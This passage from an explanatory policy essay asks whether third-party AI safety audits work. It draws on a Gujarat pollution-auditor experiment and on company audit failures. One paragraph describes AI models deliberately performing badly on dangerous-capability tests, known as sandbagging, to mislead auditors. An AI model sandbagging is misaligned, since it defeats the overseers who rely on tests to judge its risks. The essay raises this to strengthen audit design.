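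Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had hired auditors to measure their air and water pollution on three visits a year. The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when the measurements for a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

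The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
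- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

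Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Average pollution at plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mainly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

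The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of independent payment. They argue that the changes support one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would continue to get work despite the spot checks. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

The false test log is the closest AI equivalent to the experiment's pollution readings, because a second auditor can rerun a test on a model just as an independent engineer can repeat a reading. The experiment gives weaker support for the idea that independent pay would correct an optimistic judgement, such as the decision to exclude six attacks, because no measurement can show whether the judgement is right.

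Gujarat later adopted part of the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, reports that the state's 2015 guidelines require random assignment of auditors. J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, adds that auditors' work must be double-checked. Gujarat has thus taken the choice of pollution auditor away from the audited business. Kingman found no country that did the same for company audits.

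### Where the comparison with company audits breaks down

Company auditors check accounts against detailed accounting standards and follow separate standards for how to do the audit. Brundage and colleagues say that advanced AI has no accepted criteria that are detailed enough. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which can help with documentation and independence but cannot define how much risk of a cyberattack is acceptable. An association of AI evaluators has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers topics including access and conflicts of interest.

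Company accounts mainly describe the past, whereas a safety framework is meant to prevent future harm, much of it to people who have no dealings with the developer. Accounts can also depend on forecasts, as Carillion's reported profits did, but a building contract eventually ends, and everyone can then compare its cost with the forecast. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000, ten years without one would be almost no help in telling whether the true figure was one in 100. AI auditors will therefore get little feedback on their most important judgements.

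An AI model can also respond to being audited. A manager may falsify a ledger before an audit, but the ledger does not change when the auditor opens it. A model may deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or do well on a safety test because its training included similar questions. Repeating the test could produce the same misleading result. At level 2, auditors would use access to the model's inner workings to look for sandbagging, but failing to find dangerous behaviour still does not prove that the model is incapable of it.

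AI auditors have one large advantage over financial auditors, which is that they can run the same model thousands of times, change the settings and remove the filters. KPMG could not build a hospital twice to check its estimated cost. A second auditor can also repeat the first AI auditor's tests. A regulator's inspectors could do the same, which would reduce the reliance on auditors' files that KPMG staff exploited.

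The advantage depends on the auditor's access. Outside testers have found that developers change a model during a test, limit how many questions testers can ask, or substitute a weaker version when demand is high. There are also few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety evaluation of advanced AI. If the law creates demand for audits faster than auditors can train, developers may have only a few firms to choose from, as large companies do with the Big Four.

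### Whether a weak audit is better than none

A weak audit may do harm if it persuades people to be less careful. Carillion's investors had an unqualified audit opinion only months before the company announced its losses. A customer might similarly read "substantially complied" as "safe", when the auditor had only checked that a developer followed its own rules. The damage could be greater if governments rewarded developers for being audited. Some people have proposed protecting audited developers from lawsuits, and Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad legal protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

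However, Brundage and colleagues report that outside testing by British and American government institutes identified safety issues in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. A developer that expects an outside test may also take more care beforehand.

The Gujarat experiment offers firmer evidence that an audit can change behaviour without being reliable in every case. Auditors under the reformed system still placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements, but the plants cut their pollution anyway.

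Gujarat's auditors, however, worked under a regulator that could act on what they found. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once. Duflo and colleagues also had engineers check the auditors' work. The old audits lacked those checks and were so unreliable that the regulator barely used them.

On this evidence, imperfect AI audits are worth having if somebody checks the auditors and acts on serious findings. Illinois provides some enforcement through its attorney general, but the penalties are small for companies of this size. Publishing each audit's methods will help experts spot superficial audits, but the state has nobody responsible for repeating the auditors' tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB that could repeat those tests and withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Without such a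 body, Illinois will have no equivalent of the PCAOB's deficiency rates.
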